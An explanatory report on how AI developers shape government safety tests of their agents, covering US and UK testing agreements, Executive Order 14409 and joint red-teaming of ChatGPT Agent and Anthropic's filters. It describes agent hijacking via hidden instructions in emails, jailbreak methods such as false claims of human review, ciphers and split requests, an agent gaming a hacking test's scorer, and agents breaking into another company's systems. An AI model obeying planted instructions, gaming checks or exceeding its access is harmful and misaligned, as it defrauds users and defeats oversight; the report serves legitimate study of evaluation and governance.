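# Conflicts of interest when AI developers help design government tests of their own agents

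## How a government test of an AI agent works, and where a developer's interest enters

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Governments test agents to learn what harm they could do. A test might check whether an agent could break into a company's network, or whether a stranger could trick it into handing over its owner's files. Most of this testing is done under voluntary arrangements with developers, the companies that build the models. Developers often help with the test as well as supplying the agent. They may explain how the agent works, comment on the test plan, suggest tasks or fix faults during testing. They also stand to gain or lose from the result.

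Officials who want to test an AI model before its release generally have to ask its developer for access, because the model sits on computers the developer controls. To test a car, they can buy one from a dealer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with car safety, where US officials crash cars carrying dummies into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards.

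In the United States, the government body that evaluates AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to its NIST page, its mandate is both to lead evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security and to serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in government. NIST says leading developers work with it voluntarily to evaluate their most capable models before release. Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), designs and runs its own tests. Its funding is about eight times CAISSI's $10 million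 a year, according to ABC News' figures. Third-party auditors, such as the non-profit METR, also assess developers' systems or practices, but are neither developers nor government bodies.

### Why an agent is harder to test than a chatbot

To test a chatbot, a tester sends it questions and marks the answers. An agent takes actions, so the tester also has to build an environment for it to act in.

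In a hypothetical case, a developer sells small firms an agent that reads their email, matches invoices to orders and pays them from the firm's bank account. A government institute wants to know whether a fraudster could divert a payment by emailing an invoice that contains hidden instructions for the agent, an attack that security researchers call agent hijacking. The testers build a fake inbox and a fake bank, put such an invoice in the inbox, run the agent and check where the money goes.

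Whether a payment fraud succeeds in a test depends partly on the model and partly on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and so makes it an agent. If the scaffold holds every payment to a new account until a human approves it, the fraud probably fails. Without that rule, the same model may pay. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, left agent tests out of its 2026 testing guide, *Best Practice*. It did so because they raise extra questions about how reliable the agent is, how to design the scaffold, and how to configure the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which an agent can do no real damage.

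Test results also depend on chance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models. The same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions, and rewording a request without changing its meaning could make an agent fail. A single run may understate the danger because a fraudster can send the email again. The US AI Safety Institute measured the effect of repeated attempts in January 2025, using an agent built on an Anthropic model from October 2024. Across five malicious tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% of the time with 25, according to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

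Testers also limit how long an agent can work, usually by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a hacking task the strongest models could finish four times out of five, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million, and a report could accurately give either figure.

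### The steps of a test, and who could decide them

A test begins with a choice of which danger to test for, and in which product. When the testing company Scale AI built a set of 600 chemistry questions with CAISSI, the government chose the subject, a Scale executive told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A developer that takes part in this choice could steer it in its own favor. The maker of the invoice agent may know from its own trials that the agent resists tricks in the body of an email but falls for tricks in attachments. If it persuades the institute to test email text by arguing that most customers' invoices arrive that way, the result will be accurate but flattering. The developer could also use the same knowledge to direct testers to the attachments, a weakness that outsiders might take weeks to find on their own. Most of the case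 for working closely with developers rests on this kind of help.

Next, the test's designers have to decide what counts as harm. The agent might send money to the fraudster, but the bank's own checks block the transfer. It might forward a login code without any money moving, or the owner might click "approve" without reading. A developer can argue in good faith for excluding each of these cases because other safeguards exist or the human was at fault, but each exclusion lowers the measured rate of harm.

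The choice of test cases, the individual tasks or scenarios the agent faces, can change the result more than any definition. In the 2025 hijacking test, the strongest attack already in the public test suite worked 11% of the time. NIST reports that American and British testers then wrote attacks for that particular model and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best attack worked 81% of the time. If the developer had supplied the cases, it would have had a strong incentive to choose familiar ones, because its engineers would already have trained the model to resist them. Seeing the cases early would give it much the same advantage. This is why Scale held its questions back from the models, and why UK AISI wants guarantees that developers won't log testers' queries, a demand it made in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, before its 2025 renaming.

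At least before release, the developer decides which version of the model testers get and how much access they have to it. In that account, AISI asked for a version without the usual safety training, the power to switch safeguards off, and a way to train the model further. In the United States, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which reported more than 40 completed evaluations as of May 2026. The developer also controls how much time testers have before release. By UK AISI's early estimates, a light automated test took one to two weeks, and full testing by human experts took several weeks. If the maker of the invoice agent hands it over ten days before launch, the company has in effect chosen the light test, even if the plan called for full testing.

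Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to show the most it can do: rewriting instructions, improving the scaffold, raising the token cap. Suppose the institute also asks whether a criminal could use the invoice agent's model to run fraud against thousands of firms. Here a weak performance is reassuring, and the easiest way to get one is to use a tester who doesn't know the model well. The people who know it best work for the developer. AISI therefore wanted regular technical discussions with them, covering their elicitation techniques and the results of their own internal tests. But a developer could hold back its best techniques without anyone outside noticing. Its internal results could also bias the testers in a less obvious way. The International Network advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large gaps, since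 a gap may mean that someone has misconfigured the model. This is sensible, but testers who look for errors only when they disagree with the developer will drift towards agreeing with it.

Scoring often requires judgment, because an automatic scorer can miss an agent's mistakes. If the scorer for the invoice agent checks only that each invoice ends up marked "paid", an agent that pays one of them twice will pass. The Princeton researchers found this kind of fault by reading transcripts of a customer-service test. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, and the accuracy scores alone would not have revealed them. Scorers can also credit an agent for a task it didn't do as required. In one case from NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, an agent in a hacking test was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular software flaw.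 It flooded the server with data instead, and the scorer counted this as a success. Such errors make a model look more dangerous than it is, so a developer would have good reason to object, and rightly. It has much less reason to report an error that makes its product look safe. When only one interested party checks the scoring, its corrections can skew the total even if each one is valid.

A pass mark determines whether a given score, such as 2% of the fraudulent emails succeeding, means the invoice agent is safe enough to sell. The developer would prefer a mark just above its agent's score, but it can only argue for that mark once it knows the score. UK AISI said it aimed to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold. It also preregistered its methods and the form its claims would take, writing them up before it received the model. It did not offer to certify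 any system as safe because it judged the science too immature. A test of this kind may therefore end without a pass mark, leaving the developer to decide what the score means for its launch.

Developers usually fix the flaws a test finds, and the public benefits directly. OpenAI, for example, fixed flaws that CAISI reported in its ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things its agreements support. But the maker of the invoice agent could train it to reject the forty emails that worked, ask for a rerun, and have the institute report an attack success rate near zero. That rate would not show whether the agent could resist a new email. The Anthropic model in the hijacking test was much better than its predecessor at resisting known attacks, but the new attacks still succeeded.

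The last step is publication. The institute could release everything, a summary, a sentence in the developer's launch document, or nothing. It has decent reasons to withhold some material, because the working fraud emails would help fraudsters and the scaffold may be a trade secret. But a developer can cite the same reasons to keep a bad result from being published.

### Conflict of interest, bias, misconduct and capture

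Someone has a conflict of interest when what they stand to gain or lose from a test's result could sway their judgement on the test. The maker of the invoice agent has one from the moment it comments on the plan, even if every comment is correct. Saying that a person or company has a conflict of interest does not accuse them of wrongdoing.

A result is biased if the developer's interest made it higher or lower than it would otherwise have been. Proving this takes a comparison, for example with a second team that has no stake, tests the same version of the agent and consistently gets a different answer. Misconduct means that someone broke a rule or deceived the testers, for example by handing over a more cautious agent than customers will receive. Bias can occur without misconduct. An engineer who has spent a year on the invoice agent may sincerely find a test email far-fetched and successfully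 argue for dropping it. A result can also be wrong without any conflict of interest, as in the case of the flooded server.

Regulatory capture is the process by which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The term refers to the body's conduct over time rather than to any one test. Under theories of capture, it can happen without bribes or bad faith.

### Degrees of developer involvement

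A developer is least involved when it only gives testers access to its agent. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that comes close to this. NIST keeps the test data hidden from the models, though the programme starts with models that interpret images and text rather than with agents.

A test is a joint test if the developer does more than hand over the product. Commenting on plans is the mildest form of participation, since the institute still decides. It also tends to leave little public record. When CAISI drafted general guidance on automated tests in January 2026, it invited comments from anyone and did not plan to publish them, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft already reflected CAISI's experience of working with "leading U.S. AI organizations", so developers' habits can influence the guidance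 before any particular test begins.

A developer that contributes its own definitions, set-ups or tasks moves into co-design, meaning it has a share in deciding the test's scope, definitions, tasks, set-up, scoring or pass mark. Writing tasks may give a developer less control than supplying definitions, even though it is more work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authority to set a test's rules (what counts as harm, which metrics, which scorer) from the authority to add content within rules that others have set. Its example is a 2025 test of agents by government institutes, in which Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing while the scoring and analysis followed the lead institutes' framework. By the same logic, a developer that supplies the definition of an unauthorised payment may have more say over the invoice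 agent's score than one that writes half the emails.

Joint design can also produce results that no developer would have wanted. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to hijack agents, which its organisers designed with UK AISI, CAISI and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI agent can be compromised*). More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model was hijacked at least once, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Unlike in a test of one company's agent, however, several rival developers helped design the competition, and members of the public wrote the attacks.

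A veto over publication differs from all of these because a developer can hold one without influencing the test itself. Adan and colleagues consider an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer. Suppose the institute tests ten versions of the invoice agent over two years, using faultless methods, and three do badly. If the developer can block those three reports, the public sees only the seven good results.

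## What the agreements and the US executive order let developers decide

The documents that set up government tests should record any say that developers have in those tests. In the United States, these documents are the agreements that the Commerce Department's testing centre has signed with individual companies and the executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The full text of the order is public. NIST's press releases on the agreements summarise the terms but do not reproduce them.

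### The American agreements

The first agreements date from August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would also do joint research with each company on how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The memoranda were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024).

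The joint research matters more here than the access, because a company that helps work out how to measure hacking ability can affect every later test of it, even without writing any of the tasks. But "joint research" could also mean brief technical help, such as explaining why a scaffold keeps crashing, and the press release is consistent with either.

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. NIST also described the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. That is sensible when the technology changes every few months, but it leaves more for officials and companies to settle privately for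 each test. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement what changed in the renegotiation, or whether a developer may comment on a test plan or object to a report. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

In September 2025, NIST referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own blog posts for information about the security improvements that followed work by CAISI and UK AISI. So the developers published at least part of the outcome themselves. It is unknown whether they could have stopped the government from publishing more.

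Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact". According to the centre's NIST page, its staff also help industry develop voluntary standards and are to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. An official who has these duties and also tests American models has some reason to prefer good results, since a damaging one could help a foreign regulator argue for regulation. This conflict comes from the centre's own duties and would exist even if developers never commented on a test, but it is not evidence that anyone has softened a result.

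### Microsoft's announcement of co-design

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the clearest public case of co-design. The company says it is "co-developing more systematic and reproducible approaches to evaluation" with CAISI and NIST, including shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for assessing safety, security and robustness. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that the datasets and workflows were for testing Microsoft's own models.

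In this setting, a dataset normally means test cases, and a workflow is the procedure for running them. Microsoft has therefore announced that it will share in at least two of the decisions that can affect a result. It may also help decide the definitions and the scoring, depending on what a "framework" contains. The announcement does not specify who makes the final decision if Microsoft and CAISI disagree.

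Microsoft defends this arrangement by arguing that neither side knows enough alone. Government institutes and the agencies they work with have national-security expertise that companies lack, while Microsoft has experience building and running AI at global scale. Its red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, has also developed tools for detecting compromised models. A centre with CAISSI's $10 million a year would struggle to build all of that itself.

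This is a good argument for pooling methods, but a weaker one for letting a company hold the test cases that will later be used to evaluate its own products, because its engineers can train a model to pass them. CAISI could use the shared method with a second set of cases that Microsoft has never seen, and the announcement does not rule this out.

CAISI divided the work differently with Scale AI, whose chemistry questions came from a research agreement announced in February 2025. Scale wrote the questions and ran about 30 models on them. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the report itself and make the policy decisions. Scale has an interest in more testing, because it sells testing and would like to build such benchmarks for other subjects, but this is less of a problem than an interest in a particular score.

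### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with cybersecurity. Section 3 covers testing AI models for the danger of hacking. It would not cover a test of whether fraudsters can trick an invoice agent, unless the underlying model were also highly capable of hacking. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two separate jobs, and much of the confusion in later reporting comes from treating them as one.

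Officials first had to develop a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The benchmarking process is classified. Officials also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic-spying agency, makes that determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others. This paragraph of the order mentions developers only as recipients of assessments, which officials share with them "as appropriate", and gives them no formal role in writing the tasks or setting the threshold.

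The second job was to design the procedure through which companies submit their models. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes officials designing a framework that developers may then use, while in eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, the framework is "to be designed with AI developers". The order's wording is "design a voluntary framework with AI developers". eWeek's reading is the more natural one, though the phrase could also mean a framework that exists between the government and developers. Either way, the phrase applies to the framework, not the benchmark. A company that helps design the framework may influence when testers get its model and on what terms, but that role doesn't let it choose the hacking tasks.

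Under the framework, a developer can start discussions with the government about whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The framework sets no minimum period, and the developer picks the release date. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, had a 90-day period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The cut suited developers, though this alone doesn't show that they asked for it. UK AISI's early estimates are that testing by human experts takes several weeks, so a full 30 days might allow one thorough round of testing but probably not a repair and a second round.

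Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Most of these protect the model from thieves and rivals, and any serious company would insist on them. But nondisclosure requirements could also cover what the testers found. The order leaves the terms to the framework, so developers who help design it could influence what the public learns.

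Developers also work with the government to choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get a covered model early so that they can strengthen their defences. Under another section of the order, infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get access to such models where appropriate. Those operators are also potential customers. Having a model covered takes a developer time, but it may also bring early business and a reputation for having the strongest model. Some companies may therefore not want their models to score below the threshold.

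Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it should be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order does not prevent a developer from declining to take part and releasing its model anyway.

### Who had a hand in the framework

Officials talked to developers well before the framework existed. In late April they briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 19 May the National Cyber Director's office briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the planned order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing The Information. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft of the framework before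 the 1 August deadline.

A White House official said on 3 August that the administration had finalised the details of the tests and would discuss them with companies (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The companies met officials the next day, so that meeting was a briefing and probably changed little. This doesn't show whether companies had influenced the tests earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had visited the White House the week before to discuss "details of the voluntary tests" and OpenAI's upcoming models. No other public evidence connects a developer as closely to the benchmark itself, but it doesn't show that Altman changed the tests, and "tests" may be loose shorthand for the whole scheme.

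Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports instead that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen details of the framework before the briefing. The most likely explanation is that some companies commented on a draft and then waited to see the final version. Axios' later *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, fits this explanation. It reports that officials shared a draft, industry "sent back red lines", and officials then presented the framework in early August without letting anyone scan or photograph it. "Red lines" could mean marked-up edits or firm demands. Nobody has reported which red lines the officials accepted.

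The reported contents don't look like what developers would have asked for. During the 30-day review, the models would sit in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limits on employees' access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. The limits seem to apply to the developer's own staff, judging by Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). If so, a company could lose much of the use of its best model for a month, which is a lot to give up for a voluntary review.

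Other parts are easier on developers. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This gives testers something near the product customers will get, but it leaves out earlier versions that a company may already be using internally. The final framework also lacks a process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models, though in July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Axios reported the omission but did not say whether industry was responsible for it.

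Developers may have the most discretion in interpreting the definition of a covered model. The framework describes it as a closed model, one whose weights (the numbers that make it work) the developer keeps to itself, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. It doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. One of Axios' sources summed up the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The NSA's threshold may be precise, but no one can apply it until a company comes forward, and the company bases that decision on this much vaguer description.

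### Rivals who know the rules

Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the 4 August meeting. Nolan adds Google to the list and reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. She quotes a source as saying that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The White House decided not to publish the framework, so companies outside the process have had to rely on leaks.

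Smaller companies and developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, complain that this favours their larger rivals. A company that knows the rules can plan a release around the review, while one that doesn't has to decide whether to submit a model without knowing who will handle it or what its staff may do with it in the meantime. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies left out of the briefing would stay out of the review for this reason. Open-model developers also worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

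It is hard to say how much damage this does. Many companies with weaker systems would fall outside the framework whatever it contained. Some observers told Nolan that leaving out open models could even help companies that are trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Nvidia, whose chief executive argues for open models, also had staff at the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so supporters of open models had some input. The companies at the meetings also had to work from memory. But the complaint holds even if the commercial losses are small. If three companies comment on a draft rule and their competitors can't read the final version, the three have had a chance to shape it to favor their own products, and the competitors, who are best placed to notice, can't check whether they did.

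### One agency to set the standard and apply it

Mingyan Liu raises a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres as assessors, and notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, also stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

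The order is less clear on this point than its critics suggest. The "determination" it gives the director is most naturally read as the choice of the threshold. Another clause lets developers engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model is covered, but it names no agency. Axios reported that various officials would carry out the review, so the NSA may share the job of deciding which models are covered. But with a classified benchmark, outsiders couldn't detect an error no matter who made it.

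Keeping the threshold inside the NSA probably makes it harder for a developer to shift, because company lobbyists who can't see the tasks have less basis for arguing about it. But the NSA may also want to use the models it measures. According to the Congressional Research Service, a memorandum Trump signed on 5 June directs the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". That could give the NSA reasons to stay on good terms with the developers whose models it tests.

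Control over the testing centre may also be moving towards the White House. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. Cairncross's office had hosted the May briefing for developers, and the order makes him one of the officials the NSA consults on the threshold. A company with good access to that office would have a route to both the benchmark and the testing centre, though it is not known whether any company has used one.

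### How voluntary the scheme is

A developer's legal right to refuse may mean little in practice. In June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls. It then worked with the company on their security before they became available again, Forlini reports. Later that month the White House publicly pressed Meta to join the voluntary reviews (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor it was a "de facto licensing regime".

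CAISI also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement, according to NIST. A developer that refuses a voluntary test in one office may therefore still face an evaluation in another when it tries to sell to the government.

This pressure helps officials get access that a company might otherwise deny them. It also gives developers a strong reason to argue about the tasks, the set-up and the threshold, because the result of a test might keep a model off the market. The export controls on Anthropic's models are evidence that the government does not simply do what developers want, but they also gave every developer a stronger motive to influence the next test.

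*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with Trump on 29 September. The companies committed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. They will also meet regularly to work out common safety standards. The accord adds no legal obligations, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord doesn't require the government to adopt the companies' standards, but if government testers later do so, developers will have written part of the test without ever meeting the testers.

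### Britain's memoranda

The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025, and has published both. Each covers cooperation with UK AISI and plans to explore using the company's AI in public services. OpenAI's also covers investment in AI infrastructure. Neither is a purchase contract, but UK AISI is part of the department that signed them, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the same department can be a developer's tester, partner and likely customer.

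A government customer has good reasons to want an honest test. A tax office that plans to use the invoice agent would want to learn about the fraudulent emails from AISI before it loses money. But a bad result immediately embarrasses ministers who have announced a partnership, while a hidden flaw may become a problem only for their successors. The memoranda don't show which motive is stronger. The US government has similarly mixed motives, given the procurement memorandum and the order to spread advanced models through the security agencies. Unlike in the US, anyone can read what the British government and the two companies agreed.

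Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI alongside the American one, but its wording for the British agreement is more cautious. Microsoft says it will "collaborate on research", including methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. It doesn't mention shared datasets or workflows in the British agreement. This may reflect a real difference in how much of the test AISI keeps to itself, or only a difference in how the two bullet points were drafted.

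### What each arrangement gives developers

The table compares these arrangements at each step of a test. "Documented" means that developers have a say at that step, according to a public text, a press report or one of the parties. "Denied" means that the government makes the decision, according to such a source, though developers could still influence it informally. "Unknown" means that public sources don't establish whether developers have a say. The entries for UK AISI also draw on its account of how it designs tests.

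| Step | CAISI agreements in general | Microsoft's agreement with CAISI | Order 14409 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to submit a model | Documented | Documented | Documented, though under pressure | Documented |
| Danger to test for | Unknown | Unknown | Denied: the order specifies hacking | Denied |
| Definition of harm | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Denied |
| Test cases and set-up | Unknown | Documented: shared datasets and workflows | Unknown: classified benchmark | Denied |
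| Version of the model | Documented: developers often supply one with fewer safeguards | Unknown | Documented: officials only encourage near-release versions | Documented: AISI has to ask for the version it wants |
| Time for testing | Unknown | Unknown | Documented: up to 30 days before a date the developer picks | Unknown |
| Elicitation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Scoring | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Denied |
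| Pass mark or threshold | Unknown | Unknown | Denied: the NSA director decides | Denied: AISI aims to set its own in advance |
| Repairs after the test | Documented for OpenAI and Anthropic | Documented: Microsoft plans to apply what it learns | Unknown | Documented for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Publication | Documented for OpenAI's and Anthropic's own posts; any veto unknown | Unknown | Unknown: unpublished nondisclosure terms | Documented for the same posts; any veto unknown |

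## Reports of joint tests of agents

Reports of tests fill some of the gaps in the agreements. The most detailed one about an agent is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), a blog post on tests of ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and act on websites where its user has logged in. OpenAI launched the product on 17 July 2025, and both government institutes tested its defenses that summer. CAISI mainly looked for ways an outsider could take over someone else's agent. UK AISI tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop users from getting help with biological weapons.

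### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

CAISI used its access before the launch to learn how the system was built. After the launch, it attacked the product and found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites.

CAISI's testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find flaws in the product. They at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI says that CAISI reported the attacks immediately and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

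A test of hijacking alone could easily have missed this. OpenAI had run such tests and reported in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that the model resisted between 67% and 99.5% of the malicious or irrelevant instructions, depending on the test set. (A system card is a developer's report of the tests made on a model it releases.) OpenAI noted that these figures covered only the model's behaviour, not the product's other defences. CAISI's attack exploited ordinary software flaws and the model together, so it required people who understood both. Knowing the architecture in advance probably helped them too, so the case is good evidence for close cooperation.

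OpenAI describes the project as a way to explore how it could work with outsiders to find and fix flaws in agents. It doesn't specify in the post who chose the scope. CAISI designed the attack on OpenAI's product, and OpenAI made the repair and told the public about it. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) contains no findings of its own.

Small errors are hard to catch when there is only one first-hand account. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws could not be exploited, while OpenAI attributes that view to CAISI. Readers have no government report to check this against. OpenAI also doesn't say how many attempts the 50% figure is based on, or whether CAISI attacked the product again after the repair.

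### UK AISI's work from May to August 2025

UK AISI began its work in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests.

OpenAI gave the testers much more access than customers get. It provided unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the monitor models that check conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could attack others separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

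The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI also built special test configurations in response to the testers' findings. By the time ChatGPT Agent launched, four rounds had turned up seven universal attacks, some of them first developed against an older model, and OpenAI had patched all seven. Over the whole period, UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, others to better enforcement of the rules or retraining of the filters. One group of flaws allowed malicious content to go in or out without triggering moderation.

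OpenAI had a large share in setting the scope. Its own policies defined "misuse", and according to the system card, both UK AISI and CAISI attacked the biological safeguards with specific queries that OpenAI provided. This is co-design by the definition used here. It is a reasonable way to check whether a company's safeguards block what the company wants them to block, but it can't show whether the policy itself allows something dangerous.

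A separate exercise in the same system card shows how much the definition can matter. OpenAI had 16 people with relevant doctorates try to get dangerous biological help from the agent, and 16 of their 179 submissions scored above its internal risk threshold. OpenAI patched some of these and judged the others to be allowed content after manual review. It may have been right every time, since plenty of harmless biology looks alarming. But the card doesn't report how many of the 16 submissions fell into each group, and OpenAI both wrote the policy and decided the borderline cases.

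According to OpenAI's post, UK AISI concluded that the full moderation system became substantially stronger during the collaboration. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have been caught and eventually banned. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* welcomes the post and refers readers to it, but adds no verdict on ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI seems unlikely to have misreported the view of a partner that was about to link to its account. But the conclusion only compares the safeguards with those in May, and they could have improved a great deal and still been too weak.

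### Anthropic's account

Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) on the same day. The post is mostly about filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that screen conversations for attempted misuse, so it is weaker evidence about agents. Anthropic's working arrangement was much like OpenAI's, though.

Both institutes received several early versions of the filters, along with models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic gave them its safeguard designs, a list of known weaknesses, the specific requests it prohibits and its criteria for evaluating answers. The teams were in contact daily during critical phases.

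The testers got past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. Other attacks used ciphers or split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The institutes also built a system that improves attacks automatically. Shortly before Anthropic wrote the post, this system produced another effective jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its defences. Anthropic does not report the number of flaws or the attacks' success rates.

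Anthropic's testers could also watch the filter's scores in real time and adjust each attempt accordingly, which real-world attackers can't do. OpenAI similarly says that access to hidden reasoning and freedom from bans let UK AISI find failures that criminals would have had much more trouble finding. Deep access can therefore make a product look worse than it is. Both companies accepted that, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers only agree to tests they expect to pass.

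### Helping to repair a product and judging it

Testers who help repair a product need to find flaws, and any flaw is useful however they find it. Judging whether the product should go on sale requires an estimate of the flaws that remain. For that, the testers have to examine the version customers will get and compare the result with a limit set beforehand, and someone has to be willing to block the sale.

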